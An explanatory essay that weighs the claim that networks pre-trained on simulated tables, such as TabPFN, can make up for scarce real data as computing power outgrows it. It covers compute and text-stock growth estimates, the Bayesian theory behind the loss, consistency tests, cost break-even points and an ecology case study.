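# Can learning from synthetic data replace scarce real data as computing power outgrows data?

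## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning fits a predictive program to recorded examples. This takes both data and computing power, and the two need not grow together. A hospital that wants to predict which patients with some condition will suffer a complication may have treated only 200 of them. If its computing budget grows a thousandfold, it still has 200 records, because each new record requires another patient. Small datasets are common. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* uses eight datasets from one hospital system, each with fewer than 2,000 records, and treats that size as typical of clinical research. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, report that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public website for testing prediction methods, have fewer than 10,000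 rows.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the formula's predictions move closer to known answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines compute as the number of operations required to train a model, and the term is also used for the operations required to run one. With 200 records, extra compute soon stops helping, because the network can already reproduce all 200 outcomes and further training only fits it more closely to chance details in those records.

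In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose using the idle compute to generate millions of artificial tables and train a network to predict well from each of them, and only then giving it the hospital's records. Their argument has five steps.

1. Compute for training neural networks grows faster than the supply of real data in many fields.
2. Simulated datasets are unlimited, since a program can always produce another.
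3. A network trained on simulated datasets learns to predict well from small real ones.
4. More compute spent on that training makes the predictions better.
5. The range of tasks on which such networks excel will therefore widen as the gap between compute and data grows.

Two of the five authors, Noah Hollmann and Frank Hutter, list Prior Labs, a company that develops networks of this kind, as an affiliation. Both co-founded it, according to the University of Freiburg's *New AI model TabPFN enables faster and more accurate predictions* (2025). The software company SAP has since bought it, for one billion euros according to Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in EUR1B deal* (2026). The two therefore had a commercial stake in the forecast, so tests by outsiders deserve extra weight.

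### Learning before the data arrives

Pre-training is training done once, before anyone knows which task the network will face. Here it uses simulated datasets, which are small, complete tables of inputs and answers. A program written by people, called the generator, draws each table at random. A table might have 300 imaginary rows, with six columns of inputs and a seventh of answers, which the generator computes from two of the six plus some noise. The network receives most of the rows with their answers and predicts the hidden answers in the rest. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights according to the error, discards the table and draws a new one. A network trained this way is called a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Hollmann and colleagues trained the best-known PFN, TabPFN, on about 130 million tables in two weeks, using eight consumer graphics cards.

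The "prior" in that name is the set of probabilities one gives to possible explanations before seeing the data. In a small experiment by Müller, Reuter and colleagues, a generator picks a coin's chance of heads, any whole percentage from 1 to 99 with equal probability, and then flips that coin. Under this prior, the correct forecast for the first flip is 50% heads. It rises to 66% after one head, 80% after three heads in a row and 91% after ten. Such forecasts, which combine the prior with the data seen so far, form the posterior predictive distribution, and predicting this way is called Bayesian. If the generator produced mostly fair coins, the forecast after the same ten heads would be lower. After thousands of flips the two forecasts would hardly differ, but a hospital with 200 records is often closer to the ten-flip case, where the choice of prior affects the forecast considerably.

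The network takes the 200 records in the hospital's table and the new patient's details as input, and returns probabilities for the outcome. It isn't trained again, so its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Large language models do it too when a prompt contains a few worked examples. A pre-trained network that handles new tables this way is called a tabular foundation model.

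The usual Bayesian methods start their calculations from scratch for every new dataset, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). A PFN does most of this work in advance. This is called amortised learning because the initial computation is spread over all later uses. In *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) describe the same pattern of initial computation followed by rapid inference. A hospital with only 200 records can therefore benefit from large amounts of compute without owning it, because someone else has already done the initial computation.

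"Synthetic data" also commonly refers to text that a language model produces by rephrasing real documents, which developers use to train language models. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents one such method, which gets more training text out of a limited collection of web pages. The facts in rewritten text come from the original pages, so those pages limit how many facts a model can learn from it. A simulated table of imaginary patients contains no facts about real patients, but a network can learn from it how to draw conclusions from tables. Evidence that one kind of synthetic data works is therefore only weak evidence about whether the other does.

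### What support each step needs

The claim that compute outgrows data compares two growth rates, and both have to come from the field in question. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the growth in compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. Müller, Reuter and colleagues describe "a near stagnation" of data in many applications but give no number. Patient records, shop sales and sensor readings may well grow at very different rates.

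The generator can produce simulated datasets for as long as someone pays for the electricity, so their unlimited supply needs no measurement. But every table comes from the same program, and a pattern that the program cannot produce will be missing however many tables it generates. This step therefore needs an argument about which patterns the generator can produce, rather than a count of its tables.

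A proof supports the claim that the network learns to predict well, but only for tables that come from the generator. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced PFNs and showed that reducing the error on simulated datasets brings the network's output closer to the posterior predictive distribution for the generator's prior. If the network is flexible enough to represent that distribution exactly, the best possible training result matches it exactly. Only tests on real tables can show whether the hospital's table resembles those from the generator. In medicine, such tests disagree. The eight-dataset hospital comparison found TabPFN superior, along with CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees (the standard method for tables before tabular foundation models, fitted afresh to each dataset). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation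 models in clinical predictions* compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve tasks and reached the conclusion in its title.

Showing that more compute improves the predictions would require training the same kind of network with increasing amounts of compute and measuring its error on real tasks each time. Müller, Reuter and colleagues do not report such a test. They observe that TabPFN's pre-training took only 2,700 GPU hours and infer that there is much room to scale, but this does not establish what more compute would achieve. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) comes closer. It presents networks of three sizes, from 27 million to 214 million weights, and reports that accuracy rose with size in every comparison tested. Size is only a proxy for compute, though a larger network does take more compute to train on the same tables.

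The last step is a forecast, and it assumes something the first four steps do not establish, which is that people will keep having datasets small enough for the prior to matter. *SynForecast* (2026), a paper on time series, concludes that a synthetic prior loses value as more data from the target task becomes available. If our hospital pools its records with fifty others, simulated pre-training would probably help it less. The January 2025 version of TabPFN was built for tables of up to 10,000 rows. In PyCon DE's *The foundation model revolution for tabular data*, a 2026 talk, Hutter said that a version released the previous November handled 100,000 rows and that one for a million was due at the end of the month. This increase supports the forecast only if compute accounts for a large part of it, and changes in network design can also raise the limit.

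### Three meanings of "substitute"

Much of the disagreement about replacing real data with simulated data turns on what the replacement is supposed to achieve.

Replacing real data may mean that each task needs fewer real examples. Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN did as well with half of the training rows as the next best method did with all of them. In his talk, Hutter applies the result to medicine, where a study that needed only half the patients would bring treatments to market sooner. However, the comparison was with CatBoost on its default settings, and the result is an average over many test tables, so it doesn't show that 100 records would have been enough for our hospital.

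A more ambitious reading is that pre-training needs no real data. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, a current example, was pre-trained only on artificial tables and took first place on eight benchmarks. Scarcity is only one reason to work this way. Müller, Reuter and colleagues stress that a network never trained on real tables cannot have memorised the answers to a test. This matters a great deal in finance. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, forecasts changes in company earnings, a task on which a model trained on real records might simply have memorised how the firms fared. Hollmann and colleagues add that simulated tables avoid privacy and copyright problems.

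Real data can still influence training indirectly. Hollmann and colleagues chose their generator's settings by random search and scored the candidates on a collection of real development tables, separate from the tables in the final tests. The training included no real rows, but real tables helped determine what the simulated ones looked like. The company also seems not to regard simulation as sufficient. After the sale to SAP, Tech.eu quoted Hutter as saying that the next level requires "better data environments", and the company plans to draw on SAP's business data.

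Finally, "replace" could mean that no real data is needed at any point, which none of these researchers claims. A PFN needs the hospital's table of 200 records as input. Without it, the PFN can only return the average over everything the generator might have produced, like a forecast of 50% for a coin that nobody has flipped.

### Limits that the authors concede

Müller, Reuter and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The most important one for the hospital is the limited support of the prior, meaning the range of datasets that the generator can produce. They grant that this range is also less well defined than in other Bayesian methods, which makes it harder to know in advance on which data a PFN will work. Some PFNs predict well on data outside the range, while others may do poorly inside it because the network only approximates the correct answer. They describe when and why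 this happens as an open question.

They also concede that PFNs commonly lost to other methods on large datasets. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of the number of rows, and a large dataset weakens the influence of any prior. They expect better engineering to solve most of the problem, though they allow that some of it may be fundamental. They also reply that tree-based methods tend to beat neural networks on large tables, even where the neural network could fit the training data perfectly. The trees' advantage must then come from better built-in assumptions, so assumptions still matter at that scale. This is suggestive, but it does not show that a generator can supply the right assumptions.

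PFNs have other acknowledged drawbacks in everyday use: they do not show the explanation behind a forecast, and they are slow to predict. On a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, Hollmann and colleagues report that a single prediction takes TabPFN 0.2 seconds and CatBoost 0.0002 seconds. In the coin experiment, the original PFN, when shown only heads, returned the same forecast however many heads it saw, although the forecast should have risen. The network combines its examples by weighted averaging, and the average of ten identical items equals the average of one, so more compute would not have fixed this. TabPFN avoids the problem by attaching a random number to each row, which makes every row different.

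The claim does not cover language. Large-scale problems such as language modelling, the authors write, "will likely always rather profit from a non-Bayesian treatment". More recent evidence fits that expectation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examined language models trained on synthetic data before ordinary text. At equal compute, training on natural text alone did as well or better in every setting, including one in which the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

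## How fast computing power grows compared with data

Growth in compute can mean that companies buy more chips, developers use more operations in a single training run, or a dollar buys more performance. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate rate for each. The last column of the table below extends these rates over five years.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
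|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 98-fold |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 3,100-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 7-fold |

The growth rate for chips covers only new capacity. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Total capacity, which includes older chips, has grown at nearly the same pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

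Leading training runs have grown faster than chip sales because developers spend more on each one. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured growth in training compute. This pace will be hard to sustain. Runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further makes little economic sense. Leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world total tripled that year. If two companies with a fifth of the world's capacity kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that,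 their compute could grow only as fast as the total. For a five-year projection, 2.5-fold is therefore a safer assumption than fivefold.

A research group with a fixed budget gains computing power only as performance per dollar improves. Epoch AI estimates that this improves by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. A university laboratory training networks on simulated tables is limited to this rate unless it can raise more money.

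### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of a data supply is for text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text people have published on the web and when language models would use all of it. The 2024 revision starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Because the inputs are uncertain, the revision repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from a range for each. The median result is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

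Much of this text is of little use for training. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Epoch AI assumes that developers can train on 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. It also assumes that models can learn from the same text more than once, which in effect multiplies the stock by three to five. After both adjustments, it estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

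Comparing data with compute also requires the growth rate of the data stock, which nobody has measured directly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep creating pages. Villalobos and colleagues therefore looked at indirect evidence. Internet traffic was growing by 24% a year in 2016, but most of it comes from people reading and watching, not writing. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages must at least replace the lost ones. From this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of between 0% and 10% a year.

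Their second method gives a rough check on the 10% limit. They multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each one writes, and found that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The whole web, including the parts that search engines do not reach, held about 3,100 trillion. One year's uploads were about 6% to 16% of that total, which suggests that 10% may be a little low as an upper limit. The error would not matter much, because after ten years a stock growing by 20% a year would be about 2.4 times as large as one growing by 10%, and training sets have been growing by that factor every year.

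### When training sets catch up with the stock

A developer with more compute can train a larger network, train on more text, or do both. Experiments on language models suggest that the two should grow in equal proportion. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, and the best results come from about 20 tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Together these give D = √(20C/6), so the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute.

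When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, training therefore needs about 1.58 times as much text each year. After five years, compute has grown 98-fold and the best dataset size about tenfold, while the stock of text, even at 10% a year, has grown only 1.6-fold. Demand for text has then outgrown supply by a factor of six, much less than the factor of 60 from comparing text with compute directly. Text growing at 10% a year could keep up only if compute grew by no more than 21% a year. The first step of the argument therefore holds for text, even if both estimates are far off.

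Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. One method extended the past growth of training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The other applied the square-root rule to a forecast of compute. Starting from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens, they found that demand would match the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A model trained at that point would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The date could come about a year earlier because developers often train a smaller network on more text than the rule recommends, which means the finished model needs less compute to run.

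Training sets have continued to grow since then. Epoch AI estimates that those for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year over the long run, faster than Villalobos and colleagues found. It lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is hard to reconcile with the 23 trillion listed for a smaller version released the same day.

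The list ends in August 2025, and some leading developers do not publish the size of their training sets, so any figure for the end of 2026 is an extrapolation. If the largest sets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they now contain almost 150 trillion. That is half the central estimate of the usable stock, but already above the low end of its range. Estimates of compute give similar dates. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the amount at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out. Training runs would reach that amount in about three years if compute grows fivefold a year, and in about five years if it grows 2.5-fold.

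AI progress could continue even after new text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably overcome the shortage, for instance with text written by models, data from other fields and training methods that need less data. In a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. Paying people to write more is less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

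### A shared pool and a single task

Every developer of language models draws on the same pool of web text, which is running low because growing compute raises demand for it. Growing compute did not cause the shortage at the hospital with 200 patients, which would have just as few records if chips had not improved since 1990. Fitting a simple statistical model to 200 records took little compute even then.

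Other fields have data shortages like the hospital's. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* points out that robots learn from demonstrations that take up experts' time and require controlled surroundings. In telecommunications, the best way to run a network depends on where it is installed, so data from other sites may be of little use. In medicine, privacy rules, regulation and the rarity of some conditions all limit the data.

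Müller and colleagues base the urgency of their argument on compute outgrowing data, but most of the applications they describe are in areas where data was limited long before compute grew so fast. These include predicting how fast RNA molecules fold, how quickly computer chips respond and how a neural network's error will fall during training. For training errors, more compute even increases the supply of real data, because every new training run adds another record. They also exclude language from their claim, although the widening gap between compute and data is best documented there.

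There is already plenty of spare compute for simulated pre-training, even if the gap between compute and data stops widening. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, by the end of 2025. TabPFN's pre-training took 2,700 hours of processing on consumer graphics cards, which that many H100s could complete in less than a second.

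### What the position paper cites

Müller and colleagues cite two Epoch AI databases for the growth of compute, one on hardware and one on notable AI models. The hardware database, which records the performance of over 180 AI chips, supports their point but contains nothing on the supply of data. The model database does list training set sizes, and Villalobos and colleagues used an earlier version of it to calculate the 2.4-fold annual growth in those sizes. That figure measures growth in the data developers use, not in the data the world produces, but it doesn't show stagnation.

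Müller and colleagues cite no source for their claim of "near stagnation" in real data. The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues would have supported that claim for text.

The claim that computing power outgrows data is wrong in some fields if "data" means volume. Villalobos and colleagues mention a forecast that genomics would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But the hospital lacks cases, and volume is a poor measure of those. Sequencing its patients' genomes could add millions of columns to the table, which would still have 200 rows. A more defensible premise is that the number of separate cases grows slowly in many tasks, which is plausible for rare diseases but doubtful for online sales.

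### Data that exists but is hard to use

A common objection is that data is plentiful and developers only lack access to it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* notes that almost all recent models have relied on the public web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied around 80% of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that messaging applications such as WhatsApp hold about as many again. With a high estimate for the indexed web, the total could reach 3,000 trillion. But the private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets more than double in size every year. They also doubt that developers could use most of it. Training on private messages would violate the privacy of the people who wrote them, the text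 is probably of lower quality than web pages, and competing companies own different parts of it.

For a single task, better access to data could bring a more lasting benefit. If the hospital could use the records of fifty similar hospitals, it would have about 10,000 more cases, and growing compute would not use them up. Data sharing is therefore a serious alternative to simulation where the law and the patients allow it, but often they do not. Businesses are just as reluctant to release their linked databases, which is one reason researchers simulate those too. Sharing also cannot help much with a disease that has only a few hundred patients worldwide.

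In other cases the hospital has many scans but few diagnoses. Specialists may have had time to diagnose only 200 of its 20,000 scans. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* reviews a method for this situation called prediction-powered inference. An existing model predicts a diagnosis for every scan. The analyst measures the model's average error on the 200 diagnosed scans and subtracts it from estimates based on the rest. The method uses real scans from the hospital's own patients, which a generator cannot provide. It helps little if the existing model predicts poorly, and the 200 diagnosed scans must be representative of the others.

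## How a network learns to predict by training on simulated datasets

Müller and colleagues (2021) begin each round of a PFN's training by drawing a hidden rule from the prior, such as a coin's chance of heads or a formula that turns six columns of a table into an answer. They use the rule to generate a dataset and withhold some of its answers. The network predicts the withheld answers from the rows that still have answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the network would have given the correct answers higher probabilities.

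In one of their generators, the rule is a small neural network. The program picks the network's weights and number of layers at random, feeds it random inputs and records its outputs as the answers. The PFN receives the inputs and the visible answers, but never the rule. Every round uses a new dataset, so memorising old ones does not help. Müller and colleagues point out that the PFN cannot overfit, however long it trains.

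The number of visible rows varies between rounds, which prepares the network for tables of different sizes. The network is a transformer, the design that language models also use. Its main operation, attention, updates each row with a weighted average of information from other rows. A visible row receives information from other visible rows, and a row with a hidden answer receives it only from the visible rows, so the forecast for one patient does not depend on which other patients need forecasts. Unlike language models, which mark the position of each word, the original PFN does not mark the position of each row, so the order of the patients does not affect its forecasts. If the answer is a number, such as days spent in hospital, the network outputs a histogram of probabilities.

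When our hospital uses the finished network, it enters its 200 records as the visible rows and the new patient as a row with a hidden answer.

### What the loss measures

Training needs a number that says how bad a prediction was, known as the loss. Let D stand for the visible rows with their answers, x for the inputs of another row and y for its hidden answer. The network gives y the probability q(y | x, D), and its loss on that answer is −log q(y | x, D). With natural logarithms, giving the correct answer a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. Training tries to reduce the average loss over everything the generator produces:

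L = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

Reducing this average moves the network towards Bayesian prediction. To see why, let p(y | x, D) be the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighting each rule by its probability given D.

Now imagine collecting all the simulated datasets that have the same D and the same x. Their hidden answers differ, because different rules can produce the same visible rows. The generator draws rules with the prior's probabilities, so the hidden answers in this collection occur with exactly the frequencies p(y | x, D). The average loss is therefore

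L = E[−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and the average now runs only over x and D. Adding and subtracting log p inside the sum splits it into two parts:

−Σ p log q = Σ p log(p/q) − Σ p log p

The sum Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The remainder, −Σ p log p, is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. Averaging over x and D gives

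L = E[KL(p, q)] + E[entropy of p]

The entropy does not depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the loss L only by reducing the KL divergence. The loss is lowest when the network returns the posterior predictive distribution for every dataset the generator can produce.

A finite network cannot reach this minimum if no setting of its weights reproduces p exactly, and training may stop too early. Because the loss is an average, a kind of dataset that turns up once in ten million rounds hardly affects it, so the network can be badly wrong on such datasets without noticeably raising the loss. The loss does not constrain the network at all on datasets that the generator never produces. The derivation also does not show that the prior is right. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* stresses that even exact Bayesian prediction is only as valid as its assumptions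 about the data.

Since the entropy is usually unknown, the loss alone does not show how close a network is to the exact solution. Researchers therefore test PFNs on problems where that solution is known. One is the Gaussian process, a standard model of smooth curves for which a formula gives p exactly. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on data simulated from a Gaussian process and tested it on datasets of up to 2,000 examples. Its loss came very close to that of the exact solution, and the gap shrank as they trained on more simulated datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result for a different estimation problem, using priors with only two, five or ten possible distributions so that the exact answer was easy to compute.

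### Three heads in four tosses

Suppose a generator picks a coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin five times and hides the last toss. The first four tosses are then equally likely to contain zero, one, two, three or four heads. Among a million simulated coins, about 200,000 will show three heads and one tail in those four tosses.

Most of these 200,000 coins favour heads, but some are fair coins that happened to land on heads three times. Their fifth toss comes up heads about 133,000 times and tails about 67,000 times, so the correct forecast for heads is 0.67. The general formula for this prior is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which here gives 4/6.

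The network is not given the formula. After seeing three heads in four flips, it forecasts heads with probability q. Each hidden head raises q with a strength of 1 − q, and each hidden tail lowers q with a strength of q. With 133,000 hidden heads and 67,000 hidden tails, these effects balance when 133,000 × (1 − q) = 67,000 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.67.

A network that always answers 0.75, the share of heads so far, has an average loss of 0.654 on these coins. Answering 0.67 reduces the loss to 0.637, which is the entropy, the part no forecaster can avoid. The difference of 0.017 is the other part, the KL divergence.

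Simulated coin flips often repeat the same few patterns, but simulated tables almost never repeat. So a PFN for tables has to generalize from similar tables, and the derivation does not guarantee that it will do this well.

### Why the original network could not count

The original PFN can learn the answer 0.67 if every simulated coin has four visible tosses. It fails when the number of tosses varies, because attention takes averages. Each visible toss receives a relevance score s, and its weight in the average is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all visible tosses. Identical tosses have the same score and carry the same information, v. For n heads, the average is

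n × exp(s) × v / (n × exp(s)) = v

The number of tosses cancels out. Further layers do not help, because each again receives n identical items. If the tosses include both heads and tails, the result depends on the proportion of each but not on the total number of tosses. The original network must therefore give the same forecast for 3 heads in 4 tosses, 6 in 8 and 300 in 400, although the correct forecasts are 0.67, 0.70 and 0.75.

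No setting of the weights then reproduces p, so the network cannot reach the lowest possible loss. The problem is less severe for tables with many numerical columns, which seldom contain identical rows, but duplicating every row of the hospital's table would still leave the original network's forecasts unchanged. Besides the random numbers that TabPFN attaches to rows, Müller and colleagues suggest in their position paper adding an empty item to every average. If the empty item has the same score as the others, its weight is 1/(n + 1), so the result changes with the number of tosses.

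### Testing for Bayesian behaviour

Nobody knows the correct posterior predictive distribution for most real problems. Falck, Wang and Holmes propose a test that works without it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecast must have the martingale property, which means that adding examples the forecaster itself generated must not change the forecast on average.

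After three heads in four tosses, the correct forecast for the coin is 2/3. If the forecaster then generates a fifth toss, it produces heads with probability 2/3, which raises the next forecast to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. It should not change, because the generated toss adds no information about the coin.

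A network can pass the test without following the intended prior. For example, a forecaster that always reports the share of heads so far also passes. After three heads in four flips, it forecasts 3/4, which is wrong under the uniform prior. The next flip moves its forecast to 4/5 or 3/5, and the average of these, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities for heads and tails, is still 3/4.

Falck and colleagues applied the test to older language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. They gave the models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, but failures were more common with 100. Small errors add up over a long sequence, so longer tests are harder to pass.

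In their position paper, Müller and colleagues ran a small version of the test on a PFN, using 100 simulated datasets. The standard deviation of its forecasts shrank slightly over the first few generated examples and then settled. They count the shrinkage as a violation, which is correct if they averaged the forecasts before computing the standard deviation. But individual Bayesian forecasts do become narrower as examples accumulate. In the coin example, the standard deviation falls from 0.471 to an average of 0.466 after one generated toss, even though the forecaster is exactly Bayesian.

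The martingale property lets a PFN measure uncertainty that a single forecast doesn't show. A forecast of 50% heads can come from a coin known to be fair or from one that nobody has tossed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) notes that PFNs do not report how uncertain an estimated average is. It proposes having the network generate many possible continuations of the dataset and using the spread of the averages across them to measure the uncertainty. *TabMGP* (2025) applies this idea to TabPFN. The result matches the ordinary Bayesian answer if the network's forecasts are Bayesian, so violations of the martingale property make these uncertainty estimates less reliable.

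Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, examined a related kind of consistency in six tabular foundation models. In one example, they had a model predict a wine's quality rating without using its colour. They then had it predict the colour, as well as the rating for a red and for a white, and averaged the two rating predictions, weighted by the predicted probability of each colour. The direct and indirect forecasts differed for every model on every dataset. For version 3 of TabPFN, the gap on the wine data was 2 percentage points on average and 66 points for the worst bottle.

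Such gaps mean that at least one of the forecasts is some distance from the truth. Both could still be exact Bayesian forecasts, because they are based on different information. The indirect forecast uses the colours of all the other wines, and the direct forecast does not.

### What pre-training costs and when it pays

If pre-training costs T, a conventional method costs c per dataset and the network costs a per dataset, then the network breaks even after

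N = T / (c − a)

datasets. All three costs must be in the same unit, such as processor hours, energy or money.

TabPFN's pre-training took 2,700 GPU hours, or about 0.075 seconds per simulated table. In their position paper, Müller and colleagues compare five seconds of TabPFN with four hours of tuning for its competitors. If all processor hours cost the same, TabPFN's savings cover the cost of its pre-training after about 675 datasets. If the conventional method costs less per dataset, as an untuned tree-based model may when it has to make many predictions, TabPFN never recovers that cost.

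The largest reported speed-ups are over conventional Bayesian computation. Its most accurate general method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes a long random walk through possible rules, visits probable rules more often, and approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough. The first four rows of the table below come from the 2021 paper. The last comes from *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), in which Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues predicted how a neural network's accuracy would change during the rest of its training.

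| Problem | Conventional method | Reported speed-up | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with unknown settings | Finding the single most probable settings | over 200-fold | GPU for both |
| Gaussian process with unknown settings | MCMC | 1,000- to 8,000-fold | GPU for the PFN, CPU for MCMC |
| Neural network with uncertain weights | Fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior | 1,000-fold | GPU for both |
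| Neural network with uncertain weights | MCMC | 10,000-fold | GPU for the PFN, CPU for MCMC |
| Learning curves | MCMC | over 10,000-fold | one CPU for both |

These figures exclude pre-training, and all of them come from simulated data that match the PFN's prior. In the 2021 paper, the PFN and MCMC also ran on different kinds of processors, although Müller and colleagues chose a CPU for MCMC because it ran faster there.

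The learning-curve comparison is the fairest, because both methods used the same prior and the same processor. The most accurate MCMC run took 103 seconds per curve. A small PFN was slightly more accurate and took 0.006 seconds, about 17,000 times faster. The most accurate PFN was larger and took 0.05 seconds, about 2,000 times faster than the MCMC run. Training this larger PFN on ten million simulated curves took about eight hours on one GPU. By the formula above, the time it saves equals its training time after about 280 curves. Adriaensen and colleagues then tested it on 20,000 real curves, which would take the same MCMC method 24 days at 103 seconds each.

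### Related methods

Neural posterior estimation is another form of amortised learning from simulations, but it predicts the hidden rule instead of the next answer. Scientists often want the rule itself. A physicist, for example, may want to know which settings of a simulator could have produced a measurement. The loss is E[−log q(rule | data)], and the derivation above works the same way with the rule in place of y. However, a rule with many parts is much harder to describe than a single answer. PFNs avoid this difficulty by predicting the answer directly.

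Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) arranges simulator settings and simulated measurements as a table so TabPFN can predict the settings. It cautions that the outcome depends on how well TabPFN's own prior fits the simulator.

Neural processes are even more similar to PFNs. They too predict hidden answers from visible ones, and Klötergens and colleagues classify PFNs as a type of neural process. Müller and colleagues see the training data as the main difference: neural processes learn from a fixed collection of real datasets, whereas PFNs learn from a generator designed to express a prior.

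### Estimating animal diets from isotopes

For most tables, nobody can write down the process that produced the data, but ecologists have an explicit model for the data they use to estimate what animals eat. They compare isotopes, such as those of carbon and nitrogen, in the animals and in their possible food. The standard program, MixSIAR, fits a Bayesian model by MCMC, which takes minutes to hours.

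In *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026) trained three PFNs on millions of datasets simulated from MixSIAR's own model. The networks return probabilities for the share of each food in the diet, so they estimate a hidden part of the rule that generated the data, as in neural posterior estimation. Because the conventional method uses the same model that generated the training data, any difference between its results and the networks' must come from the computation.

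Parnell and colleagues tested the networks on 400 new simulated datasets with known true diets. They fixed the test procedure before generating the data. On the three designs with MixSIAR's usual assumptions about errors, the networks were 3% to 4% less accurate than MCMC. The networks' 95% intervals contained the true share 96% to 97% of the time, about as often as MCMC's did. On a fourth design, the average accuracy was similar, but the networks were 8% to 12% less accurate on the datasets where MCMC had run long enough to give a stable answer. The networks took less than a second per fit, compared with 42 to 60 minutes for a long MixSIAR run.

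The gap grew when the data differed from the simulations. On one design, it rose from 4% to 13% when extreme errors were more common than the model assumes. On real data from geese, the network and MixSIAR disagreed by up to 27 percentage points about the share of a single food. MixSIAR is not a reliable reference there, because its model describes the geese poorly and changing its assumption about errors shifted its answer by about as much.

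Of the changes Parnell and colleagues tried during development, only longer training clearly improved accuracy. Tripling the number of training steps roughly halved the gap to MCMC, from 8–14% to 4–5%. The loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

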